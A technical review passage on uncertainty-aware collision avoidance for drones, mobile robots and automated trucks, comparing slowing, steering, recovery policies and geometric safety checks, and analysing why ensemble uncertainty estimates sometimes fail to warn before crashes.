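On a highway, the danger depends on the difference in speed between vehicles. If a truck travels at 25 m/s and a car behind it at 35 m/s, the car closes at 10 m/s. If the truck slows to 15 m/s, the closing speed doubles and the impact energy roughly quadruples. A penalty based only on the truck's own speed would make the slower truck appear safer.

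A car following the truck at the same speed is also at risk. If its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the car travels 37.5 metres before it starts to brake. If it then brakes at 3 m/s² while the truck brakes at 4 m/s², it needs a gap of about 64 metres to avoid a collision.

Stopping doesn't help against a pursuer either. A person walking at 1.5 m/s approaches a stationary robot at that speed, but gains only 0.5 m/s on one retreating at 1 m/s. *OmniRisk* (2026) describes a more extreme case, a drone that dodges balls and other thrown objects at closing speeds of up to 15 m/s. If the drone hovered when uncertain, it would stay in the path of anything aimed at it. In simulation, with six objects moving at 10 m/s, the drone succeeded in 84% of trials by dodging, compared with 8% for another planner.

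The argument for slowing down is strongest when the obstacle is stationary, because halving the speed then cuts the impact energy and braking distance to a quarter and doubles the time before impact. Kahn and colleagues also saw it as an advantage that slowing down doesn't require a separate safety controller that can recover from any situation.

Azad, Huang and Li (2026) attribute most collisions in clutter to a drone moving in directions its camera doesn't cover. In *ClearNav*, they penalised speed near obstacles so that the drone would have time to avoid those that came into view late. With commanded speeds matched, this penalty alone reduced simulated collisions by 70%. The effect was statistically significant for static obstacles but not for moving ones. The penalty depends on distance rather than uncertainty, so the result supports slowing down but not any particular way of estimating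 when to do it.

A drone that steers well enough may not have to slow down much, even in clutter. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports real flights at target speeds of 3, 5 and 7 m/s through four indoor courses with increasing clutter. The drone stayed close to its target speed in all of them.

Slowing down therefore suits robots among static obstacles with nothing fast behind them, and robots early in training that can survive gentle contact. Steering away is better when something is approaching, provided there is a clear direction that is well covered by the networks' training data. In dense traffic, a mild response may be the safest. Hoel and colleagues' truck braked at only 1 m/s² while the speeding car passed in the next lane, which gave the traffic behind more time to react than hard braking would have.

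### Stopping distance on the highway

A milder response needs an earlier alarm. A vehicle travelling at speed v and braking at a constant rate a stops after a distance of v²/(2a). At 25 m/s, the truck needs 78 metres to stop if it brakes hard at 4 m/s², and 313 metres if it brakes gently at 1 m/s². The truck detects other vehicles up to 200 metres away.

Even if the truck brakes gently, at 1 m/s², as soon as it detects the stopped vehicle 200 metres ahead, it hits that vehicle at √(25² − 2 × 1 × 200) = 15 m/s. Braking hard, at 4 m/s², from only 50 metres away leads to the same impact speed. Stopping in 200 metres would take about 1.6 m/s², but the truck has no braking option between 1 and 4 m/s².

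With hard braking, the truck has 122 metres to spare. It covers that distance in 4.9 seconds, so the alarm can be delayed by at most that long. If the truck asked a person for help instead, as the model car does, the person would have to understand the situation and start braking hard within those 4.9 seconds. An alarm that comes early enough for automatic braking can therefore be too late for a person to respond.

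A lane change in this simulation takes four seconds, and the truck cannot abort it. In that time, the car travelling at 55 m/s gains 120 metres on the truck. The networks therefore have to disagree before the lane change starts, because even an accurate alarm would be useless after that.

Small drones also need room to stop. *Aero-VPA* (Lee, 2026) describes a simulated drone that slows gradually as ensemble members disagree more, and finally brakes to a hover. The drone responds to a new speed command after 0.24 seconds, then approaches the new speed with a lag of 0.5 seconds. After a stop command, it therefore travels about as far as it would in 0.74 seconds at its original speed, which is 1 metre at 1.36 m/s and 3.7 metres at 5 m/s.

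### The cost of too much caution

Caution can also keep a robot from becoming familiar with a situation. In the earlier example of a robot among pedestrians, the variance penalty counted 8 points against the direct heading. If the robot always takes the detour, that penalty never shrinks, even if the direct heading is safe.

The responses differ in how much data they provide about unfamiliar places. A robot that slows down still enters the unfamiliar place and records what happens there, but only at low speed. One that steers away learns almost nothing about the path it rejected. Asking for help can also yield useful data if the robot records how the person gets through, but a good driver will provide few examples of collisions.

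One remedy is to seek out uncertainty during training. *Nothing to Disagree About* (2026) contrasts MOPO, which subtracts an uncertainty estimate from the reward, with Plan2Explore, which steers towards uncertainty to explore. Lütjens and colleagues' schedule, which suits only simulation, moves from seeking uncertainty to avoiding it.

Vehicles on real roads need a safer way to collect the missing data. Hoel and colleagues suggest using the uncertainty estimate in real traffic to identify situations that engineers should add to the simulator. The vehicle can then remain cautious on the road while engineers train its networks on the same situations in simulation. This works only if the simulator reproduces whatever made the situation difficult, which is easy for a stopped truck but may be harder for a pedestrian's odd behaviour.

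Another way to collect examples of imminent collisions without crashing a drone is to record them from a bicycle, as in DroNet, because a cyclist can ride toward an obstacle and stop in time. But the images don't show what would have happened after different steering commands, which a collision predictor for planning needs to learn.

### Recovery policies

Engineers can give a robot a second, recovery policy for escaping dangerous situations instead of making it more cautious everywhere. Feng and colleagues trained a main navigation policy in simulation, froze it and ran it for 50,000 episodes. They then used these episodes to train a separate network to score the risk of a collision within the next four seconds if the main policy stayed in control. The recovery policy takes over when the score reaches 0.634 and returns control when it falls to 0.317. The gap between the two thresholds prevents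 rapid switching.

The recovery policy receives a reward for lowering the risk score and a penalty if the main policy collides or runs out of time after getting control back. The penalty discourages the recovery policy from returning control too soon.

Feng and colleagues considered warning time when choosing their threshold. On runs held back from training, the threshold had to detect at least 90% of dangerous cases and warn at least half a second ahead on average. The chosen threshold detected 90.0%, with a false-alarm rate of 1.14%. Half a second is still short, enough for a pedestrian walking at 0.7 m/s to cover 35 centimetres, and some warnings will be shorter than the average.

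DUGM-R estimates uncertainty about how obstacles will move, not uncertainty from the networks' lack of training data. The robot tracks moving obstacles with a laser scanner and marks their likely positions on a map, with a spread that grows the further ahead it predicts. Allowing for unexpected acceleration adds a spread of 25 centimetres along the direction of travel after one second, and the total spread in that direction cannot exceed 80 centimetres.

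Even without the recovery policy, this map reduced collisions. They occurred in 25.6% of 90 simulated runs, compared with 47.8% when the map ignored uncertainty and 45.6% when every predicted position had the same large spread. The same-spread control is much like Kahn and colleagues' constant caution, and its higher collision rate also supports varying caution with the situation.

Adding the recovery policy reduced simulated collisions from 25.6% to 13.3% and raised timeouts from 5.6% to 10.0%. In 24 runs with a real robot, collisions fell from five (20.8%) to one (4.2%), while timeouts rose from none to three (12.5%). The three runs that timed out still reached the goal after the 45-second limit. Successful runs rose only from 19 to 20, so on the real robot the policy mostly replaced collisions with delays. The drop from five collisions to one could be due to chance, but collisions also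 fell in simulation.

The robot's average speed in successful simulated runs rose from 0.117 to 0.138 m/s with the recovery policy, so the policy didn't work simply by slowing the robot down. A conventional planner had the lowest collision rate in the same tests, at 3.3% of runs, but it timed out in 61.1%.

The main weakness of DUGM-R is that it relies on a trained risk network to trigger recovery. Kahn and colleagues argued in 2017 against relying on a network trained to recognise danger, because it may judge a completely unfamiliar situation to be safe. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the recovery policy can take the robot into situations unlike those in the risk network's training data. Training several risk networks and adding the spread of their predictions to the risk score would combine the two approaches, but Feng and colleagues did not test this.

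A recovery controller can also cause collisions. Lee added a hand-written one to the simulated drone. In a pilot test of the first version, this controller was flying the drone in 10 of 11 crashes, mostly into obstacles beside or behind the camera. The revised controller remembers obstacles for 15 seconds and can retrace the drone's path. Across 180 simulated forest missions, it reduced crashes from 72.2% to 22.2% and raised successes from 21.1% to 52.2%, while timeouts rose from 2.8% to 23.3%. These figures measure the effect of the hand-written controller, not of slowing down when the ensemble disagrees.

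## Why some real collisions raised no alarm

Slowing down, steering away, braking and asking for help can prevent a collision only if the uncertainty estimate rises in time. It may fail to do so for at least six reasons. Researchers have measured some of these directly, while others are inferences from crashes that nobody fully diagnosed. Several of the clearest measurements come from networks trained for other tasks, such as predicting how a pushed block will move, and apply to collision predictors only by analogy.

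### Scenes that are new only to people

The networks in an ensemble can agree about an unfamiliar input if it resembles one they were trained on. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters. The networks agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1. Collision-prediction networks can likewise agree about a dangerous situation because it resembles a safe one.

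*Nothing to Disagree About* measured such a case. Three networks predicted how a camera's view would change as a simulated robot pushed a T-shaped block. When the floor turned slippery partway through a run, the block slid on instead of stopping. The prediction error grew to 2.8 times its normal size, but the disagreement between the networks fell to 0.77 times its normal level. Changing the lighting, which did not affect the physics, raised disagreement more than any change in friction did.

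The networks received the last three images, which contained evidence that the floor was slippery in how the block had responded to earlier pushes. But the networks had not learned to use this evidence, and each image on its own showed nothing unusual. A more varied ensemble would probably not help, because none of its members would use the evidence either.

The same cause may explain why the uncooperative pedestrian didn't raise the uncertainty estimate of Lütjens and colleagues, but that remains an inference.

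### Obstacles missing from the sensor data

An obstacle that the sensor doesn't register can't affect how much the networks disagree. If a scene with a branch and a scene without one produce the same depth image, each network gives the same output for both. The resulting error can be large. In the block-pushing study, prediction error rose elevenfold at the step when an unexpected shove moved the block, but disagreement did not change.

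The forest drone's failures in the hardest stand probably raised no alarm. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* reports that the drone's filter could fill gaps in a branch that the camera had partly recorded, but couldn't restore a branch that was missing entirely. The drone's three networks presumably agreed before those failures, but this is an inference.

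Shrinking the camera image before it reaches the network can also hide an obstacle. Kahn and colleagues' drones reduced each image to 16 by 16 pixels. With a 90° field of view, each column of pixels would cover about 5.6°. A rod 2 centimetres thick and 1 metre away covers 1.1°, so it would fill a fifth of a column's width and largely blend into the background.

*Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs* (2025) uses camera images and sorts an indoor robot's simulated collisions into groups, including those involving thin protruding objects, featureless walls and glass doors.

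The collisions that raised no alarm probably include some where the camera failed to capture the obstacle and others where the network misread it. Inspecting the network's exact input from the last second before each crash would show which occurred. The first problem calls for a better sensor, and the second for more varied training data.

### Networks that are wrong together

Disagreement between networks has little effect if every network predicts a very low collision risk. Suppose an ensemble's logits have a mean of −10 and a standard deviation of 2. The mean alone gives a collision risk of 0.005%. Adding two standard deviations multiplies the odds by 55, but raises the risk to only 0.25%. Under the simplified speed rule used earlier, with c = 5, the robot would slow from its target of 1.6 m/s to 1.58 m/s.

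Raising the risk to 50% would require λ = 5. With that setting, a mean of −4 and a spread of 1 would give a risk of 73% instead of 1.8%, so the robot would move very slowly through many places that are probably safe.

The evidence that collision predictors reach such low logits is indirect. It comes from Kahn and colleagues' simulated drone, which was no safer with the constant of 10.

More direct evidence of overconfident ensembles comes from another kind of predictor. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026) tested an ensemble of five networks that forecast the movements of a four-legged robot. Over 100 steps, or two seconds, the errors were usually larger when the networks disagreed more, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But the true values fell within one standard deviation of the forecast only 4.6% of the time, compared with the expected 68% or so. If the errors followed a bell curve,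 the spread of the networks' forecasts would be about 17 times too small.

The spread is too small partly because the five networks share a set of layers, so their forecasts can differ only in how they use the information those layers retain. The networks also start each new step from the ensemble's average forecast, which stops their differences from accumulating. When Singh let each network continue from its own forecasts, the share within one standard deviation rose to 33%. By the same calculation, the spread was still less than half as large as it should have been.

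A planner that only compares the spreads for different movements could still use such an ensemble. Kahn and colleagues' risk-averse estimate is more sensitive to the error, because it multiplies the spread by λ and adds the result to the mean logit. If the spread were 17 times too small, λ would have to be 17 times as large to have the same effect.

Training the networks separately doesn't guarantee useful disagreement either. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), a study of networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that separately trained networks can reach highly correlated solutions, so their predictions cluster around the same mistake. McAllister and colleagues argue that even a perfect Bayesian estimate could fail on unfamiliar input, because it only describes which networks fit the training data. For example, a system trained in cities might still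 make confident mistakes on country roads.

*On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) suggests that ensembles often detect novel inputs well because each network makes different mistakes in separating novel from familiar inputs, and combining the networks cancels some of those mistakes. This explanation doesn't depend on the networks' disagreement.

### Dropout that understates doubt

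*Uncertainty-based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) compared ensembles with dropout in two simple simulated tasks. In one, an agent had to navigate between two rooms on a 12-by-4 grid. During training, it always started on the left, with its goal on the right. Seven test layouts moved the start and the goal one column at a time until they had swapped sides. In the other, the agent landed a rocket on a pad in the upper left, and five test layouts moved the pad towards the lower right.

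The ensembles had ten outputs on top of shared layers. Some versions added fixed random priors, as Hoel and colleagues did. The dropout networks used concrete dropout and made 40 or 80 passes. A situation counted as novel if its uncertainty exceeded the average for familiar situations by more than one standard deviation.

The researchers scored each method by F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of novel situations detected. The best ensemble reached 0.903 on the most altered landing task. If novel and familiar situations were equally common, flagging everything would score 0.67. If the threshold also flagged 16% of familiar situations, as it would with a bell curve, a score of 0.903 would mean detecting about 95% of the novel ones.

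Sedlmeier and colleagues found that the ensembles' uncertainty rose as the layouts became less familiar and was also higher where the agent earned less reward. Dropout's uncertainty varied widely, with no apparent relation to the size of the change in layout and no clear pattern with reward. Doubling the number of passes helped only somewhat. The study directly measured dropout's failure to detect novelty, but it did not measure collisions.

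Dropout did better than an ensemble in Flögel and colleagues' tests among pedestrians, so the failure is not universal. Their high dropout rate may explain part of that result. When a layer sums its units' outputs and scales up those that remain after dropout, a dropout rate of q gives the sum a variance proportional to q/(1 − q). Raising q from 5% to 50% therefore makes the standard deviation 4.4 times larger for the same weights and input.

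Evidence from other tasks mostly favours ensembles. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that, on unfamiliar letters, uncertainty grew much faster with each network added to an ensemble than with each added dropout pass. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, reports that ensembles consistently outperform approximate Bayesian methods in several benchmarks, but that the advantage narrows when the individual networks are properly calibrated.

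### Too few networks

Even when networks disagree as they should, a small ensemble measures that disagreement only roughly. If the logits are normally distributed, the standard deviation calculated from B networks typically has a relative error of about 1/√(2(B − 1)). The last column of the table below gives the chance of seriously underestimating the true spread, meaning the spread that a very large ensemble would show.

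| Networks | Typical error in the spread | Chance of less than half the true spread |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 22% |
| 5 | 35% | 9% |
| 10 | 24% | 1% |
| 50 | 10% | Practically zero |

With a mean logit of −3, a true spread of 2 and λ = 2, the risk-averse estimate of collision probability should be 73%. If the measured spread is only 1, the estimate falls to 27%. Because the robot uses the same few networks for every image, an underestimate may persist as the robot approaches an obstacle instead of averaging out.

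This cause rests on calculation, since none of the collision experiments traced a crash to a small ensemble.

### Thresholds set on familiar data

As with Hoel and colleagues' vehicles, a threshold set on familiar data does not limit how many dangers the alarm will miss in other conditions. In the block-pushing study, the threshold gave false alarms in 5% of normal runs. On the slippery floor, where the predictions were worse, the alarm went off in only 2% of runs.

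Rescaling the spread only partly corrects the problem. Singh fitted a correction on nine recorded episodes and tested it on the tenth. It restored the expected share of errors within one standard deviation but not within two, so large errors remained more common than the spread implied. On episodes the networks had never trained on, the evidence was mixed.

### Checking the path with depth geometry

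A robot can also check a planned movement without using its learned predictions. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) compared such checks with the outputs of six navigation agents that follow written instructions through simulated buildings. Under the usual simulator settings, between 38.5% and 56.8% of the agents' successful runs included a collision.

The researchers then tested which signals predicted a collision within the next three moves. The last column leaves out places where an obstacle had already blocked the agent.

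| Signal | AUROC | AUROC for first contact |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own outputs | 0.301–0.673 | 0.478–0.645 |
| Depth geometry | 0.759–0.832 | 0.714–0.851 |
| Movement history | 0.862–0.981 | Cannot warn |

The agent's outputs were its probability of stopping, how evenly it spread its scores over the options, and the margin between the top two scores. The benchmark didn't test ensemble disagreement, so it doesn't show that an ensemble would do equally badly. One agent's AUROC of 0.301 is still somewhat informative, because reversing the signal would give 0.699. But the direction of the signal varied between agents, and depth geometry still scored higher for that agent, at 0.826.

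The geometric signal is the distance between the robot's body and the nearest point in the depth image after the planned step. Pham and colleagues built a guard that blocks forward steps with less than 5 centimetres of clearance and steps that have already failed. When collisions stopped the agents instead of letting them slide along obstacles, the guard removed 62% to 98% of collision steps.

For one agent, the share of runs that reached the goal without a collision rose from 29.1% to 39.2% with a guard that used depth images, and was 61.3% when the guard used the simulator's map of free space. With depth images, about half of the remaining collision steps occurred when the guard tried to steer the agent away and it hit a boundary that the image did not show. Some of these boundaries exist only in the simulator, which can limit movement where there is no visible surface.

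*Learning Safe Humanoid Navigation from Reduced Order Models* (2026) reports trials of a real humanoid robot with unfamiliar obstacles, including thin cardboard tubes that are hard for a laser scanner to register. The learned policy collided in 6 of 20 trials without a safety filter and in none of 20 with it. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, although the tubes must have been detectable in whatever sensor data the filter used.

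### Novelty inside the driving network

Wang and colleagues built their failure alarm, InFeR, into the network that drives the robot. The network compresses each observation O into a code Z and uses the code to choose an action A. Training maximises

I(A; Z) − βI(Z; O),

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The code therefore keeps information that helps predict the action and discards much of the rest. Its distance from the standard bell curve serves as the novelty score.

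The alarm threshold is based on familiar drives held back from training. When the alarm goes off, the system identifies which part of the image contributed most to the score. If the problem is on one side, the robot turns away from it. Otherwise, it retraces its path. After several failed attempts, it asks for help.

The table gives results from 20 real trials of each kind. A correct request for help counts as handling the failure.

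| Failure | Detected | Handled | Handled with random recovery moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacked-out camera | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dead end | 100% | 95% | 75% |
| Blocked path with a way out | 100% | 75% | 55% |
| Obstacle suddenly close | 90% | 85% | 55% |

The robot also completed a 300-metre route through a building and a park without help. These results show that one network can detect several kinds of failure without an ensemble, but the researchers chose obvious failures. The threshold's statistical guarantee covers only false alarms on drives similar to the familiar ones, not the share of dangers detected in new places.

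### A second sensor and a default risk

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, combine a camera with a laser scanner. For each object, their system scores the risks from movement, height differences, sharp edges and heat. It combines the four scores, each between 0 and 1, as

risk = 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)(1 − r₄).

If the system has no usable evidence for a factor, it sets that score to 0.25. An object with no usable evidence for any of the four factors therefore gets a total risk of 1 − 0.75⁴, or 68%. If the evidence is weak, the system raises a low score part of the way towards 0.25. Missing evidence makes the robot more cautious, whereas the members of an ensemble can all predict a low risk without any relevant evidence. A safety filter uses the total risk to steer the robot further away from the object and adjusts commands that would take it into a mapped obstacle.

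In simulation, the robot drove around a shallow hole, while a robot with an earlier filter fell in. The researchers had tilted the laser scanner 17° downward to measure the bottom of the hole. The score rose only from 0.449 to 0.463 when the robot drove past an object at 0.8 m/s instead of 0.2 m/s, although an impact would have sixteen times the energy. The robot also made two deliveries in a simulated restaurant, but Zheng and colleagues report no collision rates.

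### Which causes the checks address

| Cause | Depth guard | InFeR | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| New only to people | Addresses it if a surface is close | Shares it | Addresses only its four kinds of risk |
| Missing from the sensor data | Shares it | Shares it | Addresses it if the laser scanner registers the obstacle |
| Networks wrong together | Addresses it | Replaces it with one network that can be wrong | Addresses it for mapped obstacles |
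| Dropout understates doubt | Addresses it | Addresses it | Addresses it |
| Too few networks | Addresses it | Addresses it | Addresses it |
| Threshold set on familiar data | Mostly addresses it | Shares it | Partly shares it through hand-set values |

The depth guard's threshold is a physical distance, so it means the same thing in a new building. With the same 5-centimetre threshold, the guard removed 94% of collision steps in a second set of tests with a different camera arrangement and robot body. But like the forest drone's geometric check, it misses any obstacle that is absent from the depth image.

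CRA keeps an object on its map if the laser scanner detects it, even if the camera doesn't recognise it, but gives no risk score to an object that only the camera detects. It could therefore miss a glass door that the laser passes through, even if the door's frame is clearly visible in the camera image.

Comparing each prediction with what happens next can reveal a slippery floor, which none of the three checks would recognise. In the block-pushing study, the prediction error doubled on the slippery floor and rose fivefold after the shove. The error is only known one step late, which may be early enough to slow down before the next turn but not to prevent a collision already under way.
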